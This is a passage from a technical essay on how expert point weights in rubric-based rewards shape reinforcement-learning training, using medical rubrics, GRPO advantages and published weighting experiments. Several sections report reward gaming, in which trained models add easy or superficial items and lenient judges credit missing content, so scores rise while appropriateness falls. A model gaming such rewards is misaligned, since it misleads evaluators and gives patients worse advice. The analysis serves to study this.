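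The average score kept was 0.95, so an answer could fail something essential and lose only a twentieth of the total. This is largely because the rubrics are long. If 15 criteria all had equal points, failing one would still leave 14/15, or 0.93. A high value shows that any single failure takes little off the total in a long rubric, even when the expert has ranked the criteria sensibly.

### Moving points off essential criteria

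To find out whether the tests can detect bad weighting, Aich and colleagues deliberately misweighted the 35 rubrics. In each one, they reduced the points on all essential criteria by the same factor and gave the removed points to the other criteria, keeping the wording and the total the same. They made three versions of each rubric, aiming to move 25%, 50% and 75% of all the points, but moved less where an essential criterion would otherwise have had no points left.

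| Average over 35 rubrics | Original | 25% moved | 50% moved | 75% moved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rank correlation | +0.189 | −0.522 | −0.562 | −0.562 |
| Share on essential criteria | 0.717 | 0.471 | 0.246 | 0.083 |
| Score kept | 0.956 | 0.974 | 0.988 | 0.996 |

The correlation turns negative at the first step and then hardly changes. It depends only on the order of the criteria, so moving more points has no effect once the inessential criteria rank above the essential ones. The share keeps falling, so it better measures how many points have moved. The score-kept measure rises steadily, but it starts so close to 1 that even extreme damage adds only 0.04.

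Aich and colleagues also ran 17 measures of rubric quality on the altered rubrics, and the scores on 16 of them didn't change at all. The exception was the only measure whose formula includes the points. Even careful reviewers could also miss bad weighting if they read a rubric for clear and relevant criteria.

The experiment shows that the test results change when someone moves points away from the criteria the panel calls essential. It can't show that the panel is right about which criteria are essential, because the same panel's votes determined both which points to move and how to score the result.

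### How far to trust the panel

Each member of what the abstract calls "an expert panel" is a one-line description that GPT-5.5 receives before voting. For the ambulance task, the five members are a medical director, a paramedic who reviews cardiac cases, a cardiologist, a protocol compliance officer and a documentation auditor. A model wrote these descriptions from the task alone, so it could not tailor them to the rubric's criteria.

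The roles may draw attention to different parts of a task, but all five votes depend on what the same model has learned. If GPT-5.5 hasn't learned that a particular step matters in cardiac care, the simulated cardiologist and paramedic will probably both miss it. An expert who gives that step 10 points would then appear to have weighted it wrongly.

Five votes would be a small sample even from independent people. Ayre and Scally calculate how many "essential" votes a panel needs before chance becomes an unlikely explanation, using the usual 5% limit. A panel of five needs all five votes, and a panel of ten needs nine. Aich and colleagues count a criterion as essential if at least three of five members call it essential, which would happen half the time if the members flipped coins. Ayre and Scally's calculation also assumes that members vote independently, so five matching votes from one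 model are weaker evidence than five from different people.

Aich and colleagues repeated part of their work with three other models, Claude Opus 4.8, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Deliberate damage to the wording of criteria again lowered their content validity ratios. But the check didn't cover the tests of points, so a different model might flag a different set of rubrics as backwards, or none. This is a real possibility because, as noted earlier, two successive models from one family barely agreed on the importance of omissions from clinical notes.

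Another of their experiments suggests that models can find fault with rubrics too readily. They asked Claude Opus 4.8 to name the defect in each of 540 rubrics, including 60 they hadn't altered, and it recognised only 18% of those 60 as sound. The model and task were different from the panel's, but the result is a reason not to assume that the panel is right whenever it disagrees with an expert.

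### "Essential" does not mean "worth more points"

Lawshe's ratio measures how many people consider an item essential, not how important they think it is. If all five physicians agree that an answer to the man with chest tightness must be in a language he understands, the ratio is 1. If three of them think a question about chest pain at rest is essential and two would leave it out, the ratio is only 0.2, even if the three would give it 10 points. The ratio can't distinguish a criterion that divides the panel from one that everyone considers borderline.

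An expert can also have good reasons for giving an essential criterion few points. In a programming task, for example, it might be essential to save the result under the right filename so that other programs can find it, but almost every attempt will get this right. Handling damaged input files might be less essential but much harder. An expert who gives these criteria 1 point and 5 points is rewarding difficulty, as the staff who marked the veterinary examinations partly did. Compared with the panel's votes, these points would seem to be in the wrong order.

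*Not All Criteria Matter* has a model choose which of two criteria is more important for judging answers to a particular request, which is closer to what points are supposed to express. The model sees each pair in both orders, and a preference counts only if it is the same both times. Making the model compare criteria avoids the problem of 15 of them all being "essential". But the method still relies on the model's opinion, and a preference doesn't show how many more points a criterion deserves.

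Penalties cause a separate problem. Aich and colleagues acknowledge that they measured the size of the points, not how penalties and other special scoring rules work. An answer to the man with chest tightness that omits only the warning signs scores 0.79 in their test but 14/20, or 0.70, under HealthBench's rule. The 0.79 equals the min-normalized score because the answer earns credit in both calculations for avoiding the false reassurance.

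The gap can be much wider. In the haemophilia rubric, two 10-point criteria cover the call for help, and the sizes of all the points total 35. Under the test, an answer that fails just one of these criteria keeps 25/35, or 0.71. But an answer without the call for help fails both, and it scores only 5/25, or 0.20, on HealthBench even if everything else is right. For rubrics with penalties like these, the score kept can greatly understate how much an essential failure lowers the HealthBench score.

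### What a human panel would add

Comparing GPT-5.5's votes with those of human experts would show whether the model's votes are a reasonable substitute. *Comparing Human Expertise and Large Language Models Embeddings in Content Validity Assessment* (2025) made a similar comparison for personality tests. It calculated content validity ratios from the votes of ten psychology graduate students and used those ratios as the baseline for an automated method.

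Human votes would also make the average correlation of 0.195 easier to interpret. If panel members' ratings correlated with each other at only about 0.2, the experts who wrote the rubrics would disagree with the panel no more than its members disagreed with each other. If the members' ratings correlated at 0.8, there would be much more reason to doubt the experts' points.

No study of this kind with a human panel seems to have been published. In the closest studies, people judged whether criteria or whole rubrics were acceptable. For *MedDialogRubrics* (2026), a benchmark of medical consultations, three experts vote separately on each criterion, which is kept if at least two vote for it. *Agent-ValueBench* (2026), which tests the values that AI agents act on, had psychologists rate whether 60 rubrics were suitable for formal evaluation. It reports ratings from a second round, after the first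 led to repairs. Like the expert review in *PRBench*, these reviews can remove a bad criterion but don't determine how many points the remaining ones deserve.

*Case-Specific Rubrics for Clinical AI Evaluation* (2026) comes closer to testing the points by looking at their effect. For each case, two clinicians each independently compare three to five AI-written clinical notes, pick the best and the worst, and write a rubric. A rubric passes only if the best note's lowest score, over repeated grading, is higher than the worst note's highest score. This would catch points that contradict the clinician's own judgment of those two notes, but if the notes are very different, many sets of points would pass. Since the two clinicians can also choose different criteria, their points don't directly measure disagreement either.

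A panel of ten people would have to make about 9,000 judgments to cover the 60 rubrics from GDPval and Terminal-Bench, because each person would judge roughly 900 criteria. If the panel members also set their own points, nobody would need to infer a criterion's importance from the word "essential".

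## How a change in points changes the reward

No published study seems to measure how much physicians' points for the same medical rubric differ, but we can use the three answers to the man with chest tightness to calculate how much a given difference would affect the reward. Answer Z contains only the advice to see a doctor the same day. Answer X adds the warning signs. Answer Y includes the same advice and warning signs, and asks about his medicines and earlier heart trouble, but it also tells him the cause is probably muscular.

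### The effect of one more point

Let R be an answer's score before any clipping, D the maximum achievable score, and v the verdict on a criterion, which is 1 if the answer meets it and 0 if not. When a physician adds a point to a positive criterion, the maximum becomes D + 1, but the answer earns the extra point only if it meets the criterion. The score changes by (v − R)/(D + 1), which for most rubrics is close to

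change in R ≈ (v − R) / D

An extra point of penalty leaves the maximum alone. It lowers R by exactly 1/D if the answer commits the fault and has no effect otherwise. With physician A's points (+10, +6, +4 and −8, so D is 20), one more point has these approximate effects:

| One more point on | X (R = 0.80) | Y (R = 0.60) | Z (R = 0.50) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seeing a doctor the same day | +0.01 | +0.02 | +0.025 |
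| Warning signs | +0.01 | +0.02 | −0.025 |
| Question about medicines and heart trouble | −0.04 | +0.02 | −0.025 |
| Penalty for false reassurance | 0 | −0.05 | 0 |

X already has 80% of the credit, so an extra point for something it contains raises its reward only slightly, while an extra point for the question it leaves out lowers it by four times as much.

If an answer meets every positive criterion and incurs no penalty, v and R both stay at 1 however physicians assign the points. A blank reply likewise stays at 0. Disagreement over points affects the scores of answers in between. Of these three, Y is the most sensitive because it meets only some of the positive criteria and also incurs a penalty.

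### How far physicians' differences spread a score

Suppose many physicians set points for this rubric, their points for each criterion vary around physician A's with a standard deviation of σ, and a physician's choice for one criterion is independent of the others. The small effects above then combine into an approximate standard deviation for the score:

spread of R ≈ (σ / D) × √(sum of (v − R)² over the positive criteria + number of penalties incurred)

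For X, the sum is 0.2² + 0.2² + 0.8², or 0.72. If σ is 2 points, the spread is 2/20 × √0.72, or about 0.08. For Y, the sum is 3 × 0.4² + 1², or 1.48, where the 1² comes from the penalty. With the same σ, the spread is about 0.12.

The 2 points and independence are both assumptions, and independence is probably not quite right. If physicians differ mainly in how generous they are with points, their scores will agree much better than the points they assign, because doubling all the points doesn't change any score.

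A change in points affects the reward less in a longer rubric. With m positive criteria worth p points each and no penalties, the formula reduces to (σ/p) × √(R(1 − R)/m). For an answer that scores about half, a σ of 2 points gives a spread of 0.05 with 11 criteria worth 6 points each, and 0.025 with 44. Random errors in the judge's verdicts shrink in much the same way in the analysis by Bhattarai and colleagues. In both cases, shared errors don't average out, so a habit common among physicians, such as underrating follow-up advice, would still affect the reward however long the rubric is.

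### A second physician changes the order

Even a spread of 0.1 can matter, because training uses only the comparison between answers. Suppose physician B accepts the same four criteria and agrees with every verdict, but assigns +10, +3, +7 and −3, which keeps the maximum at 20. Physician B thinks the question about medicines and heart trouble matters a good deal, and considers the remark about muscles a minor fault in an answer that still sends the man to a doctor today.

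If the three answers form a GRPO training group, their scores and advantages are as follows. No score is negative, so clipping has no effect.

| Answer | Score, physician A | Advantage | Score, physician B | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 0.80 | +1.34 | 0.65 | −0.12 |
| Y | 0.60 | −0.27 | 0.85 | +1.28 |
| Z | 0.50 | −1.07 | 0.50 | −1.16 |

Physician A's points make X much more probable and Y slightly less so. Physician B's points make Y, including its false reassurance, much more probable and X slightly less so. X's score is only 0.15 lower with Physician B's points than with Physician A's, but its advantage falls from the highest in the group to just below zero because Y's higher score also raises the mean.

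Both physicians discourage Z about equally, so a model trained on either rubric would learn to say more than "see a doctor today". The choice of physician determines whether it also learns to guess at a harmless cause.

### What averaging the points hides

A developer with two sets of points might average them. The averages are +10, +4.5, +5.5 and −5.5, so X and Y both score 14.5/20, or 0.725. Their advantages are +0.71 each, and Z's is −1.41. Training then makes both X and Y more probable, which neither physician's points would have done alone. In a group of only X and Y, the advantages would be zero and the rubric would have no effect.

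Two physicians who had both written 4.5, 5.5 and −5.5 would produce the same rewards, so a developer who keeps only the average can't tell whether the physicians agreed or held opposite views about which answer is better. A developer who keeps both sets of points can see the disagreement, because Y's score differs by 0.25 between the physicians while Z's stays the same.

Averaging raw points also gives more influence to the expert who assigns more points. If physician A had halved every number, to +5, +3, +2 and −4, the average with physician B's points would give X 0.70 and Y 0.77. The ranking would then follow physician B's because B used larger numbers. Rescaling each physician's points to the same maximum before averaging avoids this, but it doesn't avoid the tie.

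### Trade-offs between answers

Bhattarai and colleagues write the difference between two answers' rewards as a sum over the criteria. Each term is the criterion's share of the points times the difference between the two answers' results on it. A term is zero when both answers get the same verdict, so only the criteria on which they differ determine which answer scores higher.

X and Z differ only in that X gives the warning signs. X will score higher for any physician who gives that criterion any points. More generally, if one answer meets every positive criterion the other meets and at least one more, and incurs no extra penalty, no disagreement over points can reverse their ranking. Decision analysts say the first answer dominates the second.

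X and Y differ on two criteria, the question about medicines and the false reassurance. Y earns the points for the question and loses the points for the reassurance, so X scores higher exactly when the penalty is larger than the reward for the question. X therefore scores higher under physician A's points (a penalty of 8 and a reward of 4), while Y scores higher under physician B's (a penalty of 3 and a reward of 7). Disagreement between the physicians about the +10 and the warning signs, however large, would not affect this comparison.

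If the physicians' points vary around A's as before, with a standard deviation of 2 on each criterion, the gap between the penalty and the question averages 4 points, with a standard deviation of about 2.8. Assuming a normal distribution, about 8% of physicians would reverse A's ranking and put Y above X. If the standard deviation on each criterion were 3, about 17% would. These figures are modest because A's points separate X and Y fairly clearly. Reversals would be much more common for Y and Z, at about 28% with the smaller standard deviation, because A's gap is only 2 points and three criteria contribute to it.

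A change in points can change two answers' advantages even when it can't change their order. X beats Z under both physicians' points, but X's advantage has a different sign under each because the group also includes Y. Dominance fully determines the advantages only in a group of two, where the better answer gets +1 and the worse one gets −1 regardless of the points.

### What dividing by the standard deviation removes

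GRPO's advantages don't depend on the maximum achievable score, because dividing by the group's standard deviation cancels it. *ViRA* (2026), which adapts GRPO for models that work with very large images, proves that multiplying all of a group's rewards by the same positive number leaves the advantages unchanged. For physician A, the program could use the totals 16, 12 and 10 without dividing them by the maximum score.

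This simplifies the earlier table of effects. Adding one point to the question about medicines lowers X's score by 0.04 but leaves X's total at 16. The only change that matters for training is that Y's total rises by one.

It also means that nobody can make a prompt count for more by scaling up all the points in its rubric. *Controlling Sharpening in LLM Post-Training* (2026) describes this cancellation for a method that multiplies the rewards on some prompts to change how much the model learns from them. GRPO's standardization cancels the multiplier unless the developers leave out the division by the standard deviation.

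The same property can produce surprisingly strong updates from small differences in reward. *ViRA* considers a group of twelve answers in which eleven have the same reward and one has slightly less. The lower-scoring answer gets an advantage of −3.32 however small the gap is, while a wrong answer gets −1 when half the group is wrong. Likewise, if a single rubric criterion separates one answer from the other eleven, the advantages are the same whether the physician gave that criterion 1 point or 10. A criterion's points matter only relative to those of the other criteria on which the answers in the group differ.

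Leaving out the division wouldn't resolve the dispute between the two physicians. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) compares GRPO with Dr. GRPO, which omits the division, and DAPO, which changes which groups contribute to training. Without the division, X, Y and Z get +0.17, −0.03 and −0.13 from physician A and −0.02, +0.18 and −0.17 from physician B, with the same signs as before.

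Clipping negative scores to zero changes the advantages. Which scores get clipped depends on where the scale puts zero, not on D, because a negative total stays negative when the program divides it by D. HealthBench's rule can produce negative scores, but *PRBench*'s min-normalized version of the same points can't, so clipping doesn't affect it.

The maximum does matter when the developers add another reward to the rubric score. Suppose they add 0.15 to the scores of short answers, and Y is short but X isn't. Under physician A's points, X still scores higher, 0.80 to 0.75. Now suppose physician A adds two more criteria worth 10 points each, and none of the answers meets them. The maximum rises to 40, and the rubric scores drop to 0.40 for X and 0.30 for Y. With the bonus, Y now leads 0.45 to 0.40.

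*The Dark Room in the Reward Channel* (2026), a study of AI agents trained with an added reward for prediction, shows that even a tightly limited extra reward can dominate the advantages if the main reward hardly varies within the group. When all the answers meet the same rubric criteria, even a 0.01 bonus for brevity determines all the differences in their advantages.

*MO-GRPO* (2025) addresses this for rewards that combine several objectives. It proves that when each of two answers does better on a different objective, rescaling one of the rewards can reverse which answer has the higher advantage. To prevent this, it standardizes each reward separately within the group and then adds the results, so scale no longer matters. If a developer treated every criterion as a separate reward, the points would drop out, and disagreement over them would have no effect. X and Y would tie again, at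 +0.71 each before any further scaling.

### The case for equal weights

A well-known line of research on prediction suggests that it often isn't worth getting the points right. In *Estimating Coefficients in Linear Models*, Wainer (1976) considered the usual problem of predicting one quantity, such as a student's later grades, from several others. The standard method calculates the best weight for each predictor. He argued that equal weights lose very little accuracy and often do better on new data because they aren't fitted to chance patterns in the original sample.

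His theorem covers k uncorrelated predictors on a common scale, with true weights anywhere between 0.25 and 0.75. He estimated that setting every weight to 0.5 would give an expected loss of less than k/96 of the variance in the outcome. Stillwell and Edwards (1979), in *Rank Weighting in Multiattribute Utility Decision Making*, note that a later paper found errors in his estimate. The average squared error over that range is 1/48 per predictor, twice his figure. For three predictors, the loss would be about 6% of the variance, so they still accept his conclusion for prediction.

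Dawes (1979), in *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making*, describes a study in which psychology students predicted the first-year grades of 90 other students from ten measures, such as test scores and ratings by peers. Their predictions had an average correlation of 0.33 with the actual grades. Adding up the ten measures with equal weights gave a correlation of 0.60. The best possible weights gave 0.69, but only 0.57 when the researchers calculated them on some students and tested them on others. Even random weights with the right signs averaged 0.51.

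Dawes concludes that experts are good at choosing which information to consider but bad at combining it. The obvious lesson for rubrics would be to have physicians write the criteria and mark which ones are faults, then give every criterion one point, so that Physicians A and B would have no point values to disagree about.

*ReFigBench* (2026) used five dimensions to score 10,000 attempts by ten AI systems to rebuild scientific figures as editable PowerPoint slides, then recalculated the results with twelve different sets of weights. The ranking of the systems hardly changed, and its rank correlation with the original never fell below 0.95. But this ranking compares averages over many attempts, while a training group compares individual answers to one prompt.

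### Why decisions are different from predictions

Wainer's result has two conditions. Each predictor must have a known direction, so that more of it is always better or always worse. The predictors must also correlate positively, as test scores and grades usually do. If students who are good at one thing tend to be good at the rest, any sensible weights will select roughly the same students.

In *Equal versus Differential Weighting for Multiattribute Decisions*, McClelland (1978) argues that real decisions hardly ever meet the second condition. Nobody needs weights to reject an option that is worse in every respect. The remaining options are each better in some respects and worse in others, so their attributes are negatively correlated. He calculates that with two attributes correlated at −0.93, equal weights explain only 12.4% of the variation in the ratings of someone whose true weights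 are 0.75 and 0.25. If the attributes were uncorrelated, equal weights would explain about 80%.

Dawes and McClelland both discuss the choice of ammunition for the Denver police in the 1970s. Policymakers couldn't agree how to weight a bullet's stopping power against the risk of serious injury and of harm to bystanders, so the researchers advising them weighted all three equally and found a bullet that everyone accepted. Dawes presents this as a success for equal weights, but says in a footnote that only eight bullets were not dominated by another, and that any weights would have led to one of those eight. McClelland points out that stopping power and safety had a correlation of −0.98. Using equal weights ended the argument, which is useful in politics, but that isn't evidence that a different compromise would have led to the same bullet.

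Stillwell and Edwards give an example with invented scores for eight cars on four attributes. Four cars are dominated. Among the other four, a buyer with weights of 0.4, 0.4, 0.1 and 0.1 should choose car 3, but equal weights would lead to car 2, which is worth 17.3% less to that buyer. The two sets of totals still have a correlation of 0.90. Two physicians could therefore easily have highly correlated scores and still disagree about the best answer in a group.

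They also report an unpublished simulation by David Seaver, who compared a steep set of weights (81, 49, 25, 9 and 1) with two alternatives. The table shows how well the resulting totals correlated, first for 1,000 options and then for the 100 that no other option dominated.

| Weights compared with 81, 49, 25, 9, 1 | All 1,000 options | 100 undominated options |
|---|---|---|
| 9, 7, 5, 3, 1 | 0.97 | 0.96 |
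| 1, 1, 1, 1, 1 | 0.75 | 0.51 |

Weights in the right order did nearly as well as the exact weights, even though the largest was only 9 times the smallest, compared with 81 times for the exact weights. This is encouraging for expert points, because people seem to use such numbers mainly to express an order. Stillwell and Edwards suggest asking for the order alone and calculating the weights from it. That would remove differences in how physicians use numbers, but physicians A and B would still disagree, because A ranks the false reassurance above the question about medicines and B ranks it below.

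### Penalties and training strain the assumptions

Penalties easily satisfy Wainer's first condition. He recommends reversing the sign of any predictor that points the wrong way, which here means giving credit for not blaming the muscles. The second condition is harder to meet. An answer that says more has more chances both to meet positive criteria and to incur penalties, so thoroughness will often correlate negatively with avoiding penalties. In the chest-tightness group the correlation is −1, because the only answer that asks about medicines is also the only one with the false reassurance. With one point for every criterion, X and Y tie at 0.67, which leaves the dispute unsettled but doesn't show that it is unimportant.

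Equal weights also let minor criteria outweigh an essential one. In an example from *Not All Criteria Matter*, an answer that correctly names Paris as the capital of France scores lower than a wrong answer with a heading and a friendly closing line.

Rare faults cause another problem. Wainer and Dawes both divide each predictor by its standard deviation to put them all on a common scale, but rubric scoring skips this step. A fault that appears in 1% of answers has a standard deviation of about 0.1, compared with 0.5 for a criterion that half the answers meet, so the step would make the rare fault count five times as much relative to the common one. Because a rare fault affects so few answers, changing its points barely alters the correlation between two sets of scores, and someone who judged the points by that correlation would conclude that the penalty for a dangerous error hardly matters.

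Equal points don't guarantee equal influence. In *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking*, Fan, Wu and colleagues (2026) show that when a judge gives each criterion a continuous score, a criterion's influence is its weight multiplied by the gap between the judge's average score for answers that meet it and for answers that don't. If that gap is 0.9 for one criterion and 0.45 for another, 10 points on the second count only as much as 5 on the first. Equalizing the gaps doesn't necessarily help. When Fan and colleagues did so for one judge, using the true labels, the share of groups it ranked entirely correctly fell from 75.3% to 70.3%.

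The argument from the equal-weights studies is weakest for training, because those studies described a fixed set of people or options. The students in Dawes's example didn't change their test scores in response to his weights, but training changes a model's answers to raise the reward. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* edited an untrained model's answers to 300 clinical cases to test which changes a summed medical rubric would reward. Naming a relevant item without discussing it raised the reward by 7.3 points out of 100, while deleting the key recommendation lowered it by only 0.9. A model's reward can therefore rise when its answer drops the key recommendation and adds a relevant term, even if good advice and relevant terms tended to appear together in its original answers.

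Training probably also makes trade-offs more common among the answers it compares. A dominated answer scores below its rival under any physician's points, so training tends to make such answers rarer early on. The remaining differences are more likely to be like the one between X and Y, where the points determine which answer scores higher. If the answers instead become nearly identical, the points will have few differences left to measure.

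## Training experiments that vary how criteria are weighted

The calculations in the previous section show how changing the points alters the reward for a few answers. Several research groups have trained models on the same criteria with different weights, which shows whether such changes affect the trained model.

### Labels, numbers and a single rating

Gunjal and colleagues ran the earliest of these comparisons in 2025. They had GPT-4o write rubrics for about 20,000 medical prompts and label each criterion as essential, important, optional or a pitfall. They then trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, with GPT-4o-mini as the judge. In one version, a program converted the four labels to 1.0, 0.7, 0.3 and 0.9 and added up the credit. In the other, the judge saw the criteria with their labels and rated the whole answer from 1 to 10. Training on the single rating produced the better model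 overall, and they describe fixed weights as potentially brittle and hard to tune.

They chose the four numbers by hand and don't report trying others. The choice of 0.9 for pitfalls was consequential. GPT-4o had also written its own numbers, from 1 to 5 for most criteria and −1 or −2 for pitfalls, but the experiments did not use them. One example rubric concerns how much sodium bicarbonate to give a patient whose blood is dangerously acidic. With GPT-4o's numbers, the pitfall takes 1 point from a maximum of 22, or 5% of the score. With the substituted numbers, it accounts for 0.9 out of 5.3, or 17%. The substitution made the pitfall nearly four times as important without any new medical judgment.

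The wording of the pitfalls could partly explain why the sum did worse. Gunjal and colleagues say they word pitfalls positively, but they instructed GPT-4o to begin each one with "Does not mention" or "Recommends", and the bicarbonate pitfall begins "Does not mention the risks". If the program added 0.9 for meeting criteria worded like that, it rewarded omissions.

A smaller experiment tested the labels themselves. Gunjal and colleagues trained the same model on about 3,500 HealthBench conversations, using rubrics that OpenAI's o3-mini wrote from reference answers, and tested it on 1,000 other conversations.

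| Rubrics used in training | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| All criteria, with labels | 37.2% |
| All criteria, without labels | 38.8% |
| Without pitfalls | 37.2% |
| Essential criteria only | 34.9% |

The model scored slightly higher without the labels, but the difference is too small to interpret. What seems to be the same set-up as the first row scored 35.9% elsewhere in the paper, so similar runs can differ by more than a point. Training on essential criteria alone may have lowered the score slightly, which isn't surprising because many HealthBench criteria test completeness.

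Gunjal and colleagues also compared rubrics by their source. Training on the physicians' HealthBench rubrics gave 34.8%, compared with 35.9% for rubrics o3-mini wrote with reference answers and 32.0% for rubrics written without them. This suggests that a model with a good reference answer can write criteria about as useful as a physician's. The comparison doesn't test the physicians' point values, because the judge gave a single overall rating in all three cases and no program added up the points.

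### Weights from pairwise comparisons

*Not All Criteria Matter* reports clearer benefits from weighting. Its method never asks for a number. It turns the pairwise comparisons described earlier into weights as follows:

1. GPT-4.1 judges which criterion in each pair matters more. If its answer changes with the order, the pair counts as equal.
2. A program fills in a table of ratios. If one criterion beats another, the table records that it should weigh, for example, twice as much. The ratio is the same for every win.
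3. It calculates the set of weights that best fits the whole table (the table's principal eigenvector).
4. If the decisions contradict each other too much, GPT-4.1 repeats the comparisons with its earlier reasons in view. The program keeps the new table only if it is more consistent.

Suppose GPT-4.1 ranked physician A's three positive criteria for the man with chest tightness in the same order as physician A did. The table shows the resulting weights for two ratios.

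| Criterion | Physician A's share | Ratio of 2 | Ratio of 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seeing a doctor the same day | 0.50 | 0.49 | 0.64 |
| Warning signs | 0.30 | 0.31 | 0.26 |
| Question about medicines and heart trouble | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.10 |

With a ratio of 2, an answer that has only the same-day advice scores just below one that has only the other two items (0.49 to 0.51), but with a ratio of 4 it scores much higher. The order of importance is the same in both columns, but the exact numbers can still change which of two answers scores higher.

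On average, the exact ratio mattered little. The researchers tested the weights on six collections of answer pairs with known preferences, using the same criteria and verdicts each time. Equal weights picked the preferred answer in 58% to 81% of pairs, depending on the collection, and GPT-4.1's weights raised this by 1.3 to 4.2 percentage points. In the four collections where the researchers varied the ratio, accuracy stayed about the same at every value they tried from 2 upwards. This supports the idea that an expert's order of importance carries most of the useful information, at least when results are averaged over many prompts.

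Some of the improvement may not come from weighting criteria by importance. Another method in the same comparison only reduces the weight of criteria that tend to be met together, so that an answer doesn't earn repeated credit for one property. It improved accuracy on all six collections, and on average the improvement was about 60% as large as with GPT-4.1's weights.

The researchers then used the criterion weights in training, with prompts from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with ChatGPT. Gemini 3.5 Flash wrote the criteria. The table gives each model's win rate against a fixed opponent on Arena-Hard, a set of difficult user requests.

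| Model | Before training | Equal weights | Less weight on overlapping criteria | GPT-4.1's comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 25.9% | 27.6% | 27.8% | 31.7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 51.9% | 56.2% | 55.5% | 59.8% |
| Qwen3-4B | 73.5% | 74.5% | 75.6% | 76.5% |

All three models scored 2 to 4 points higher when trained with GPT-4.1's weights than with equal weights, which is the best evidence here that weights can improve a trained model. However, GPT-4.1 also judged the final answers, so training with its weights could raise the scores it gives without making the answers better for anyone else. The paper reports a single figure for each model with no margin of error, and it doesn't vary the ratio in training.

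No expert set these weights. The researchers acknowledge that the weighting model may not know enough to judge importance in fields like healthcare, and they suggest using experts' comparisons in future work. A physician might find it easier to rank the call for help above the dose than to choose between 8 and 10 points. But 15 criteria make 105 pairs, too many to ask a physician to compare for every conversation.

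### Weights that change during training

In *MetaRubric*, Fan and Yoon (2026) started with physicians' rubrics. They trained models on HealthBench conversations outside the Hard subset and changed both the weights and the wording of the criteria as training went on.

Their formula mostly discards the exact number a physician assigned. It sorts criteria into four classes of severity, with starting weights of 4 (nice to have), 5 (should have), 6 (must have) and 8 (contraindication, meaning something the answer must avoid). Two criteria in the same class that a physician scored +9 and +10 would start with equal weights, and the heaviest class starts at only twice the weight of the lightest.

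At the end of each stage of training, a model grades up to 96 recent answers. Errors on any one criterion are too rare to use, so the program pools similar criteria of the same severity and compares each group's failure rate with the average. Suppose the answers fail one group of must-haves 70% of the time, and the average is 40%. The program multiplies the group's weight by e to the power of 0.1 × (0.70 − 0.40), which raises it by 3%, from 6 to about 6.2. Adjustments cannot exceed a factor of 1.2 in either direction, and a nice-to-have cannot outweigh a comparable must-have.

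These are small changes compared with the factor of 1.75 by which two experts can differ within the middle band of *PRBench*.

The method also includes a separate check that reduces the credit for a criterion if the answer doesn't contain the required content. Fan and Yoon added this check after a test on 1,000 answers in which they deleted the content a criterion asked for. GPT-4o-mini still gave credit in 82% of the cases where it had given credit before the deletion, and GPT-5.4-mini did so in 70%. With judges like these, an expert who raises a criterion from 5 points to 10 may mostly be raising the reward for answers that only appear to meet it.

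The table shows accuracy scores on HealthBench Hard for the full method and for two ways of training without adapting the rubric.

| Model | Before training | GRPO | Dr. GRPO | MetaRubric |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 8.83 | 10.56 | 13.28 | 13.02 |
| Qwen3-8B | 4.24 | 7.15 | 9.72 | 10.34 |
| Gemma-e2b | 11.23 | 13.07 | 14.94 | 15.68 |

The full method beat ordinary GRPO for all three models. But Dr. GRPO, which changes only how GRPO calculates its updates, did nearly as well as the full method for two models and slightly better for the third. Changing how scores are turned into updates seems to have mattered about as much as all the changes to the rubric and the judging.

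Fan and Yoon also tested the method with parts of it frozen. With both weights and wording fixed, the Qwen3-4B score fell by 3.17 points to 9.85, which is lower than ordinary GRPO, even though the frozen version kept the other improvements. They ran each configuration only once, so chance could explain a difference of that size. On HealthBench Hard, rewording the criteria helped more than adjusting their weights, but on questions about dental X-rays it helped less.

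The most informative result for expert points is that a fresh run using the final rubric from the beginning reached only 9.04, barely above the untrained model. If the adapted weights had better captured what matters in a medical answer, they should have worked here too. They more likely reflected what the model was getting wrong at the time, so they were useful only at that stage. A physician who gives 8 points to a must-have is usually judging what matters for patients, which doesn't change as the model improves.

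### When changing the points doesn't help

Training on a sum can also fail in a way that better points may not fix. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* describes experiments with Qwen3-4B on medical prompts from RubricHub, a dataset of automatically generated rubrics. The researchers measured the trained models' coverage, which is their score on HealthBench's ordinary criteria, and their appropriateness, which is their score on its Consensus criteria. The Consensus criteria reflect what physicians agree on and were not used in training.

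Training on the weighted sum raised coverage from 26.6 to 32.1 but cut appropriateness from 54.1 to 26.0. In a repeat of the experiment, most of the drop in appropriateness came in the first 50 of 300 training steps. The researchers attribute the drop to compensation, meaning that points for easy items can make up for points missed on important ones. A reminder to drink fluids can earn as many points as a correct decision about whether the patient needs a hospital, and is far easier for the model to produce. The model therefore learns to add easy items, which make the important advice harder to find.

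An obvious remedy is to give the important criteria more points. The researchers tripled the weight of criteria tagged as critical (13.5% of the total), set formatting and duplicate criteria to zero, and gave criteria that called for needless tests a weight of −1. If all weights started equal, these changes would raise the critical criteria's share of the positive points from about 13.5% to 38%. The table compares the result with other ways of using the rubric, each averaged over three runs.

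| Reward | Appropriateness | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 54.1 | 26.6 |
| Weighted sum | 26.0 | 32.1 |
| Weighted sum, critical criteria tripled | 25.3 | 32.0 |
| Same criteria in groups that must hold together | 34.9 | 33.8 |
| Rewritten groups with failure clauses | 36.8 | 35.0 |
| One rating for the whole rubric | 36.7 | 34.9 |

Tripling the weight of the critical criteria made no clear difference. Results for the same reward varied by about two points between runs, so the test could have missed a small benefit, but not one as large as the benefit from grouping.

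Two things may explain this. If all eight answers to a prompt miss a critical criterion, its points cancel out in the advantages, whether or not they are tripled. The training judge was also lenient about buried advice, and extra points can't teach a model to state a referral clearly if the judge already gives full credit for an obscure one. On nearly half of the physicians' criteria, a judge from the same family as the training judge passed the trained model's answer, while DeepSeek-V4-Pro, the stricter judge used for the evaluation, did not.

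### Grouping criteria

The researchers' own method, ProRubric, has a language model sort each rubric's 20 to 30 criteria into two to five groups before training. An answer earns a group's combined points only if it meets all the positive criteria and commits none of the faults, so it gets no credit for meeting only the easy criteria. The language model also rewrites each group as a short description, ending with a failure that cancels the group's credit, such as delaying urgent care.

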